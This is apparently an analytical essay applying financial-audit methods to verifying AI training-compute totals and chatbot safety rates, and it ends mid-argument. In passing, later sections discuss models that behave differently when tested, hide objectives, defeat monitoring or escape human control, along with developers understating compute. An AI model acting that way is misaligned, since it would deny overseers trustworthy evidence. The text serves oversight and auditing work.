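A practitioner can check a benchmark score by running the test again, but nobody will repeat a training run to check a compute figure, so the practitioner has to rely on records. In 2024 Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Even at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating that run would cost more than $60 million, and it would measure the new run rather than the original.

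*The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961), by Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf, proposed eight postulates, or assumptions that auditors must make before they start. One is that financial statements and financial data are verifiable. This is a fairly safe assumption about money, because companies have kept books for centuries and their banks, customers and suppliers keep matching records. For training compute, it holds only if the developer logged its runs and kept the logs.

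### The audit trail

An audit trail is the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a reported total to the individual events behind it, and vice versa. A compute total might come from a spreadsheet with one line per training run. Each line would link to log entries from the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. Each entry would give a start time, end time and list of chips, and the chips' serial numbers would link to a purchase invoice or rental contract.

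One training run takes up a single line of the spreadsheet, but it can have hundreds of log entries if the scheduler treats each restart as a new job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or nearly nine a day.

Vouching means starting from the total and looking for the records behind it. A practitioner picks runs from the spreadsheet and checks that the scheduler log contains matching jobs of the stated length. This catches overstatement, such as a run that never took place. Tracing goes in the other direction. The practitioner picks jobs from the log and checks that the spreadsheet includes them, which catches omissions. If the log shows six training runs and the spreadsheet lists only five of them, vouching those five will not reveal the missing run.

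The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, gives the same warning about unpaid bills in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence. An auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts to suppliers learns nothing relevant by testing the debts it has recorded. The auditor should instead look at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and deliveries with no matching invoice.

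Tracing finds only what the starting record contains, so if the developer deleted the sixth run from the log, tracing from the log will miss it. The practitioner therefore needs to start from a record the developer could not easily edit, such as a cloud company's bill.

### Legal thresholds and the incentive to report less

Whether overstatement or understatement is the greater concern depends on what the company gains from the figure. A company courting investors might exaggerate its training compute, but several laws give developers a reason to underreport it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes how the EU's AI Act does so. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the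 Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. McCandlish's claim about Anthropic's models refers to the same number.

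Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways to evade a compute threshold. A developer can declare a model but understate its compute, or not declare the training run at all. Comparing different estimates of a run's compute may expose an understatement, but it cannot reveal an undeclared run.

### Five assertions behind one total

A single total implies several separate claims, which auditors call assertions. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lists five categories for financial statements in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, and lets auditors use others if these are good enough to identify the likely errors. For training compute, a useful set would be:

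- Occurrence: the runs in the total took place and were part of training this model.
- Completeness: the total includes every run that the criteria count.
- Accuracy: the chip-hours, speeds and arithmetic are right.
- Cut-off: each run is on the correct side of the reporting date. A developer that reports in June and continues training in July needs a new total.
- Classification: the developer has correctly separated training from research, testing and serving customers.

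Evidence for one assertion may be useless for another. A cloud bill for ten million chip-hours is good evidence that someone used the chips, but it does not show whether they used them to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Completeness is the hardest assertion to establish when the company prefers a low figure. The practitioner can usually test the other assertions by picking an item from the total and examining it, but a missing run isn't in the total. Misclassification can also cause an omission without any deleted records. If an engineer labels a training job "research", the job stays in the log with its correct length but isn't counted in the total, and a practitioner who looks only at jobs labelled "training" will miss it.

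### How good the evidence is

Audit evidence is appropriate only if it is both relevant and reliable. The PCAOB expects auditors to gather more evidence as the risk of a material error rises, but less corroborating evidence as the quality of what they have improves. If a dashboard is wrong, taking more screenshots of it adds little.

Both regulators rank evidence by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than what they get indirectly. Originals are better than copies, and IAASA adds that documents are better than oral statements. For the chip-hours of a training run, these rules suggest roughly the following order, from strongest to weakest:

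1. Data that the practitioner extracts directly from the machines, or usage figures that an independent cloud company sends directly to the practitioner.
2. Original invoices from outside companies that the developer has stored.
3. The developer's own logs, with effective controls over who can change them.
4. Logs that many employees can edit, or a summary that someone compiled afterwards.
5. An engineer's recollection.

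IAASA stresses that such rankings have important exceptions. For example, an outside source may be independent but know little about the matter. A cloud company can confirm how many chips it rented out but may not know how many tokens the customer trained on.

The practitioner obtains evidence through several procedures besides recalculation. Inspection means reading records or examining chips. In a confirmation, an outside party such as a cloud company answers the practitioner directly in writing. In analytical procedures, the practitioner compares figures that should be related, such as chip-hours and electricity use, and investigates large differences. The practitioner also questions staff, but the PCAOB does not accept their answers alone as sufficient evidence for an important assertion.

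Most of these procedures use information the company produced. Before relying on it, the practitioner must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. If a developer exports its scheduler log, for example, the practitioner should read the query that produced the export, because one line of code could have filtered out every job from a certain team. The information must also be detailed enough. Average utilisation for a whole data centre would not be enough to check a single run, since other jobs may have used the chips more or less efficiently.

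For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires practitioners to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and check whether the company has implemented them, which takes more than asking the people in charge. For limited assurance, practitioners need only consider the process that produced the figure.

The international rules on evidence are under revision. The IAASB (2026) has proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for judging its relevance and reliability, with comments due by 15 December. It decided against rules for particular technologies, so practitioners would still have to work out for themselves what makes a training log reliable. The board's work plan, IAASB (2026), schedules the final standards for the fourth quarter of 2027.

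### Estimating Llama 3.1 405B in two ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough about it for anyone to estimate its training compute in two ways.

One way starts from the model's structure. For each token, the model makes a forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for P parameters and D training tokens the compute is

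C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The Llama Team reports training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training compute is C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations. This matches the team's published figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The other way starts from the hardware. If N chips run for L seconds each, with a peak speed of H operations per second and an average utilisation of U, then

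C = N × L × H × U.

Meta's model card, a summary of facts about the model, lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. The European Commission (2025) uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Llama Team reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the set-up, with 41% for the main set-up on 16,384 chips. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the peak rate and 41% utilisation gives about 4.50 × 10²⁵ operations, 19% more than the estimate from parameters and tokens.

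An auditor would try to explain the difference. The six-operation formula leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. This work grows with the length of the text, and Llama's training included some very long texts. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations. The hardware estimate probably includes time when the chips did no useful work. The Llama Team reports that effective training time was above 90% of elapsed time, so the table includes a 10% deduction for this.

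| Step | Operations (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 |
| Add attention and other details | + 0.27 |
| Detailed estimate from the model's structure | 4.06 |
| Chip-hours × peak speed × utilisation | 4.50 |
| Remove 10% for lost time | − 0.45 |
| Adjusted estimate from the hardware | 4.05 |
| Remaining difference | 0.01 |

The two methods agree more closely than their inputs justify. With the same adjustment for lost time, a utilisation of 38% gives about 3.75 × 10²⁵, and 43% gives about 4.25 × 10²⁵. The model card also gives only a single total for chip-hours, which may include work after pretraining. A fair conclusion is that the two methods agree to within about 10%.

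The comparison could catch some errors. Suppose a developer with the same set-up trained on 19.5 trillion tokens but reported 15.6 trillion, leaving out a fifth. If it reported its chip-hours honestly, the adjusted hardware estimate would be about 5.07 × 10²⁵. That is 34% above the simple formula's result, compared with 7% for the published Llama figures, and the developer would need to explain the gap. But if it also cut the reported chip-hours by a fifth, the gap would return to 7%, so the practitioner has to test the inputs against records.

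A figure calculated from another does little to corroborate it. Meta's card also reports greenhouse gas emissions of 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes for the three Llama 3.1 models, or about 0.29 kilograms per chip-hour in each case. Meta seems to have calculated the emissions from the chip-hours, so a mistake in the hours would have carried over to the emissions, and the two would still agree.

Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that leans towards the lower one. That may be practical for filling in a form, but it would be a poor audit procedure, because the gap between the estimates is itself evidence and averaging hides it.

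### What is missing for a closed model

Because Meta released the model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders must rely on Meta for the token count and the chip-hours. For a closed model, outsiders often have none of these inputs, and they may also not know the utilisation, the time lost to failures or the compute used after pretraining.

The missing details can greatly change the estimate. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion at a time, using the full count gives ten times the right answer. Erben and colleagues give a typical hardware utilisation of 20% to 60%, and chips can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If someone knew the exact chip-hours but neither the utilisation nor the number format,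 their highest estimate could therefore be six times their lowest.

Outsiders can try to estimate training compute from a model's performance, since models that predict text better have usually had more pretraining compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks. It would be weak evidence for a total that includes reinforcement learning, because o3 and GPT-4o have almost the same pretraining loss despite different amounts of reinforcement learning.

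### Records, and who controls them

A practitioner with access could use much better evidence. The table shows the main records for a compute figure.

| Record | What it can show | Who produces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Which jobs used which chips, and when | Developer | Staff may mislabel or delete jobs |
| Training code, settings and saved models | Parameters, tokens and number format | Developer | Covers only the runs that the developer hands over |
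| Cloud invoices and usage data | Chip-hours rented | Cloud company | Usually does not show what the customer did |
| Power data | Electricity used at a site | Power company or site operator | Combines training with everything else |
| Chip inventory | The most computation that was possible | Developer, with chip sellers' records as a check | Does not show how much of the capacity anyone used |

The practitioner usually gets cloud invoices from the developer, so they are less independent than they look. A new PCAOB rule covers this situation in financial audits, and applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors must understand where the company got an electronic document and how the company stored and processed it. They must then test whether the company changed the document, or test the controls over its handling. PCAOB staff guidance gives the example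 of PDF invoices that the company archives unmodified. How much an auditor tests in such a case depends on the risk of a material misstatement. If a developer's compute figure is just below a legal threshold, it would be safer for the practitioner to ask the cloud company directly.

Even when a cloud company directly confirms a figure, it may have a stake in the answer. Erben and colleagues point out that a cloud company's data is less useful if the company is closely tied to the developer or part of the same group. Sometimes there is no cloud company to ask. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on its own clusters, so the closest outside evidence would be chip purchases and electricity bills. Developers can also split a run between several cloud companies. To find them all, a practitioner could search the developer's payments for cloud bills that don't match any declared run.

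The best check on completeness is to account for all the time on the developer's chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. It logs 120 million for declared training runs, 60 million for serving customers, and 26 million for maintenance and idle time. That leaves 10 million unexplained, less than 5% of the total. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, which Meta achieved in its main set-up, those hours could have produced 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train an undeclared model above the EU threshold. A run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 69 million chip-hours, too many to fit in the unexplained time.

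The labels on the other 206 million hours need testing too, and power data might help. The Llama Team observed that power use can swing by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips pause together during training. Serving millions of separate customers should produce a smoother pattern, though a practitioner would need an engineer's help to interpret the data.

Records at this scale are unwieldy even when the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Averages are reasonable for a regulatory filing, but nobody can trace them back to individual jobs, so the developer would still have to keep the detailed logs for an auditor to sample. Making those logs tamper-evident would make later changes easier to detect.

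### The 30% margin and disputes over what counts

The Commission lets developers choose how they estimate compute. The estimate must, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported number, and the developer should document its assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer reported 3.79 × 10²⁵, the true value could be anywhere from about 2.65 × 10²⁵ to 4.93 × 10²⁵, a range that includes every estimate for Llama in the table.

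The margin matters more near the 10²⁵ threshold. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the true value could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. Even if a practitioner properly concluded that the estimate met the Commission's standard, readers would still not know whether the model was above or below the threshold. A developer that knowingly omits a run can hardly describe the result as its best judgement, even if the run was only 10% of the total and so within the margin.

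Deciding what to include in the total is partly a policy question. One dispute is over synthetic data, which is training text that an AI model has written. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data unless the data is publicly accessible. It also counts discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding all computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, because they worry that counting it would create an artificial distinction between companies that generate data themselves and companies that buy it.

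The choice can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer used another model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of private text for the training data, and kept one trillion of them. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token, so this added 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Counting only the text the developer kept gives 9.2 × 10²⁴, and excluding generation gives 9 × 10²⁴. The developer could also bring the Commission's total below the threshold by publishing the synthetic text, without changing the model.

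The Commission excludes compute used for exploratory research whose only benefit is what people learn from it, and for failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. So if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but if it keeps none, perhaps none of that compute counts.

Abandoned training runs are harder to classify. Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches, which makes sense if a branch failed and had no effect on the final model. But suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁴ operations on a shared starting point, continues from it in four different ways at 2 × 10²⁴ each, and releases the best result. Counting only the released branch gives 7 × 10²⁴, while counting all four gives 1.3 × 10²⁵. Comparison with the three discarded branches helped the developer choose which one to release, much as discarded samples help to select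 good training data. Excluding them also gives developers a reason to label compute-heavy work as a failed branch.

A practitioner does not have to settle these disputes, as long as the criteria specify which rule applies. But the logs must contain enough information to apply it. For synthetic data, the developer would have to record which generation jobs supplied text for which model, perhaps over many months. A label applied on the day a job started is better evidence than one the legal department added when it compiled the total.

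### Written representations

At the end of an audit, managers sign a letter to the auditor, called a written representation. International Standard on Auditing 580 requires them to confirm, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and access, and that the company has recorded all its transactions. For a compute figure, managers might confirm that the developer has disclosed every training run, cloud account and source of synthetic data that the criteria cover.

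The standard treats such letters as necessary because some facts are hard to establish without management. An auditor looking for undisclosed cloud accounts, for example, cannot search everywhere. Asking managers to sign a statement also makes them consider whether it is true, and lets the auditor hold them to it if it is not. IAASA notes that a refusal to sign can itself be evidence. Under ISA 580, an auditor must disclaim an opinion on the financial statements if management refuses to give these core confirmations, or if the auditor doubts management's integrity enough to conclude that the confirmations are unreliable.

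ISA 580 does not accept management's representation letter as sufficient evidence on its own. The compute figure is already a claim by management, and a letter repeating it adds little independent support. A letter signed by the chief executive cannot replace missing logs for a training run, nor does it excuse the practitioner from examining logs that exist.

### When the trail is missing

If a developer has deleted its scheduler logs, the cloud company's usage data might be enough. If no other evidence is available, there is a scope limitation. Confidential records do not create a scope limitation as long as the practitioner can examine them, so the published report can redact them.

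The form of the conclusion depends on how much of the figure the gap could affect. Suppose a developer has complete records of pretraining but none for a small amount of later fine-tuning. If the missing part could be material but would not undermine the figure as a whole, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion that the total is fairly stated "except for the possible effects" of the fine-tuning. If the missing records cover most of the computation, or if the practitioner cannot tell how much they cover, the possible effects are pervasive and the practitioner disclaims a conclusion. The practitioner can also withdraw where the law allows it, which is the obvious choice if managers have the logs but refuse to show them.

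None of these outcomes means that the figure is wrong. If the practitioner has good evidence of a material error, such as a training run missing from the total, the error is a misstatement and leads to a qualified conclusion or, if it is pervasive, an adverse one. A disclaimer is not a milder form of adverse conclusion, because the true figure could be exactly what the company reported or several times as large.

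Early planning can prevent some of these problems. IAASA warns that electronic records may become unrecoverable after a time, and advises auditors either to ask the company to keep them or to do their own work while the records still exist. For a three-month training run, that could mean appointing the practitioner before the run starts.

A less precise claim may also need less evidence. Suppose a developer has good records for 4 × 10²⁵ operations but has lost the logs for its reinforcement learning. The practitioner cannot confirm an exact total. But if the chip inventory and cloud bills show that the reinforcement learning used at most 10²⁵ operations, the total is at most 5 × 10²⁵. The practitioner could then give an unqualified conclusion on the claim that the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

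## Levels of assurance and materiality for safety rates

Complete records would show how much computation a training run used. A safety rate, however, is usually estimated from a sample, so the practitioner must also decide how much testing is enough and how large an error would matter. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, sets the first rate beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced. With that many users, the first rate implies about 560,000 people a week and the second implies 1.2 million.

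OpenAI estimated that new safeguards and an updated model had cut the rate of responses that did not fully follow its rules by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the rate itself, which could have dropped from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

Outsiders can measure some of this themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark of realistic mental-health conversations, built with more than 80 licensed experts. But someone has to examine OpenAI's logs to find out how many real users are in crisis and how the model answered them.

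### How a company produces such a rate

OpenAI began by writing taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what counts as a sign of distress and as a good response. A company with 800 million users can't have people read every conversation, so it would typically use a classifier, a program that flags conversations that seem to match the taxonomy. Human reviewers would then label a sample, and the company would use their labels to correct the classifier's count.

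A classifier's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, as with medical tests for rare diseases. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and the classifier flags 80% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 560 people correctly and 999 wrongly. If the company didn't correct for these errors, it would report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

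Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged conversations, but estimating recall is much harder. In this example, the classifier misses 140 people, about one in every 7,100 it does not flag. If reviewers check 1,000 unflagged people at random, there is an 87% chance that they find no missed cases, and they could easily conclude that the classifier misses nobody.

The reviewers also make mistakes. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If two reviewers err independently and equally often, 75% agreement means each is wrong about 15% of the time. If 1% of the responses were truly bad, a reviewer with that error rate would mark about 15% of them all as bad. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary conversations than on the difficult ones the clinicians rated, but a company would need to measure it before relying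 on that assumption.

OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users change. It also notes that one person can appear in several categories, so readers cannot add up the percentages.

### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple model to plan how much evidence they need. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that are materially misstated. For any one assertion, this depends on three other risks:

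- Inherent risk (IR) is how susceptible the assertion is to a material misstatement, before considering any controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's own controls will not prevent or detect the misstatement in time.
- Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it.

Multiplying them gives the audit risk:

AR = IR × CR × DR.

An error has to arise, get past the company's controls and then get past the auditor, so the three risks are multiplied.

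For a mental-health rate, inherent risk is high, because the events are rare, the definitions involve judgement and the company would prefer a low number. Suppose a practitioner puts inherent risk at 80% and wants an audit risk of at most 5%. If the developer has good controls, such as a second reviewer for every label and a log of changes to the classifier, the practitioner might put control risk at 25%. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.25) = 25%. If the controls are worthless, control risk is 100% and detection risk must be no more than 0.05 / 0.8 = 6.25%. The practitioner cannot change the developer's controls, so they must compensate for weak ones by gathering more evidence.

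Human review is an effective control only if the reviewers can keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content. A practitioner who found such a backlog would have trouble justifying a control risk as low as 25%.

An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, splits detection risk into two factors: the risk that analytical procedures and other tests miss a material error, and the risk that detailed testing of individual items misses it. If the practitioner needs a detection risk of 6.25% and the other tests would miss half of all material errors, the detailed testing can have a risk of 12.5%. The PCAOB cautions that the model does not include every relevant factor. Its inputs are judgements, and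 nobody has measured the 80% in this example, but the model still shows how a change in one risk affects the remaining work.

It also shows what happens when records are missing. Suppose the developer has deleted a fifth of its conversations, and a material error is as likely to be in that fifth as anywhere else. If d is the risk of missing an error in the surviving records, then

DR = 0.2 + 0.8 × d.

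Even a practitioner who read every surviving conversation perfectly could not get detection risk below 20%. With worthless controls, audit risk would be at least 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 16%, more than three times the target. With good controls, the practitioner could still reach the required detection risk of 25%, but only by reducing d to 6.25%, which means testing the surviving records as thoroughly as if the controls were worthless. And a company that has lost a fifth of its records may not have good controls. The deletions could be innocent, for example if users deleted their own chats, but people might be especially likely to delete their most distressing conversations, which would raise the minimum detection risk above 20%.

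### Why "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 clean cases

Suppose a developer claims that its model responds badly in fewer than 0.1% of conversations with signs of suicidal planning. A practitioner picks n of these conversations at random and finds no bad responses. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the practitioner needs a sample large enough that a model failing 0.1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

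0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A useful approximation is n ≈ 3/p. An example in the PCAOB's sampling standard is based on the same arithmetic. An auditor who tests 60 items and finds no deviations from a control may conclude that the true deviation rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding no deviations would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

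| Claimed maximum failure rate | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million |

If the sample contains one failure, the practitioner needs about 4,700 cases to support a claim of "below 0.1%". If it contains two, the practitioner needs about 6,300. The practitioner has to plan for these larger samples in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

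The sample size also depends on the audit risk model. If detailed testing is the only procedure, an auditor can tolerate a 25% risk of accepting a false claim when the controls are good, and 1,386 clean cases are enough. If the controls are worthless, the risk must fall to 6.25%, which takes twice as many cases (2,772). The PCAOB notes that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, where a sample is one of many related pieces of evidence. The usual 95% confidence level is a convention, and a practitioner with other good evidence might need less.

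Missing records can change the conclusion of a test that found no failures. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether their conclusion would still hold if every item they could not examine were misstated. If it would not, they should look for other evidence and ask why the records are missing. Suppose three of 3,000 selected conversations no longer exist and an auditor finds no failures in the rest. Counting the three as failures raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.26%.

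If 0.15% of users have a relevant conversation in a week, reviewers would have to check about two million randomly chosen users to find 3,000 such conversations, so in practice they would rely on the classifier. But suppose the classifier misses 20% of relevant conversations because those users speak indirectly, and the model also handles indirect language worse. If the model fails in 0.01% of the conversations the classifier finds and 2% of those it misses, the overall failure rate is about 0.41%. A sample of 3,000 flagged conversations would still have a 74% chance of containing no failures. Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample from the same source does not reduce it.

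### When the sampling arithmetic fails

The formula assumes independent cases, but messages from the same conversation may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands someone early on may keep responding badly. If the 3,000 cases are ten messages from each of 300 conversations, and the correlation between messages in the same conversation is 0.5, they give about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545 independent messages. A sample with no failures would then support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.55%.

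Even a perfectly drawn sample may not rule out many severe failures. If 1.2 million people a week have conversations with signs of suicidal planning, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200 failures a week. Reducing that to about one a week would require a failure rate of one in a million. To support that rate, reviewers would have to check three million cases without finding a failure, which is more cases than there are people in this group in a typical week.

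Random sampling is also the wrong way to assess the risk from people who are trying to make the model fail, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rephrasing the request until one version works. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so their odds may be much better. To assess this risk, the practitioner needs people to attack the system deliberately, but the results do not estimate how often ordinary users see failures.

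A statistical conclusion about one version of a model may not apply to the next. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's rules in 27% of cases on a difficult mental-health test, and the updated version described that October complied in 92%. A later update could lower that rate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that behaviour can change even when the model stays the same, if the company relaxes a filter, adds a tool or changes which model handles which users, which they call configuration drift. OpenAI's October safeguards included routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a test of any single model would not measure what users experienced.

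The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when someone is testing it, because the arithmetic then limits only the failure rate during tests. Sampling real conversations helps, since the model is less likely to treat them as tests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find failures from users' responses, since testing before release cannot anticipate everything. This method works best for failures that users notice.

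### What counts as a material error

Materiality depends on users' decisions, but financial auditors often start with a number, such as 5% of pre-tax profit. They then set a tolerable misstatement for each account, which is the largest error they could accept there without the statements as a whole being materially wrong when errors in other accounts are included. In one PCAOB example, a $1 million account has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000.

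A safety rate has no equivalent of profit to serve as a benchmark for materiality, so the practitioner has to start from a decision that the rate would inform. Suppose the true share of users showing signs of suicidal planning was 0.18% instead of 0.15%. At 800 million users, that is another 240,000 people a week. The difference would matter to a crisis hotline planning its staffing, but it probably wouldn't change anyone's decision about whether the problem deserved attention at all. If a regulator set a limit of 0.1% for bad responses, the difference between 0.09% and 0.11% would be material despite being tiny in absolute terms.

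Materiality depends on more than the size of an error. A small error in a company's accounts can be material if it turns a loss into a profit. The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of the misstatements they find, because fraud has wider implications than a mistake. A practitioner should worry more about one failure that an employee deleted to bring a safety rate under a limit than about a hundred random labelling errors that roughly cancelled out.

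The choice of comparison can also mislead. On OpenAI's automated mental-health test, the share of responses that broke its rules fell from 73% with the earlier version of GPT-5 to 8% with the new one, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. The tests and graders were different, and both results may be right. heise's *ChatGPT* says it is unclear why OpenAI changed the model it used for comparison. A company that published only the 89% would omit the smaller reduction, which many readers would want to know about.

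Average failure rates reflect severe events especially poorly. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations each, version A of a model gives 100 mildly bad responses, while version B gives 50 mildly bad responses and one that contributes to a death. Version B has about half the failure rate, 0.051% against 0.1%. If users consider the response that contributes to a death as bad as 1,000 mild failures, version B does more than ten times as much harm. A practitioner could verify both rates accurately and still help a company advertise the more dangerous version as safer.

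ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that a California family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. One such case would not visibly change a rate measured across 800 million users, but many people would care more about it than about whether the rate was 0.15% or 0.16%.

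Developers would do better to report severe events separately, giving a count and describing each one. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should individually examine any items for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk. For a safety report, that could mean examining every known case of serious injury or death, and searching complaints, lawsuits and support tickets for others. The tolerable number of knowingly omitted deaths would presumably be zero. The criteria would also have to define what it means for a model to contribute to a death, which auditors have no special expertise in deciding.

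### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Each level specifies what the auditors can see and how long they work, and determines which errors they could still miss. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Access | Duration and cost | What auditors could miss | Recommended use |
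|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Minimum for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; compute records; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
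| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Pilots at leading companies, then risks of greater concern |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Pilots, then uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China |

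In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were uncertain about both.

AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but its auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, while accountants need other evidence even for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields.

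Reasonable assurance has no exact counterpart either. Financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance that statements are free of material misstatement "due to error or fraud", whereas auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is closer, since its auditors could detect most concealment, but it involves monitoring a company continuously for years, which financial auditors do not usually do. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification and provides more assurance than accountants offer.

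The two systems also differ in scope, since an accountant's conclusion can cover a single figure while the AALs are meant to build confidence about a whole company. A practitioner with full access to the classifier, its change log and a good sample of conversations might give reasonable assurance on OpenAI's 0.15% without learning anything about how the company protects its model weights. An AAL-2 audit of the company, on the other hand, might never examine that figure. Brundage and colleagues prefer the wider view because a correct audit of one low-risk product can still mislead people about a company with riskier systems elsewhere. That is a good reason to audit whole companies, but anyone who relies on a single figure still needs evidence about that figure.

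### The case against behavioural assurance

Behavioural assurance means drawing conclusions about a model from what it does, mostly through tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of this can support some important claims. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

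1. Laws and guidelines increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe.
2. The main methods of assurance examine a model's outputs.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that has no such objective.
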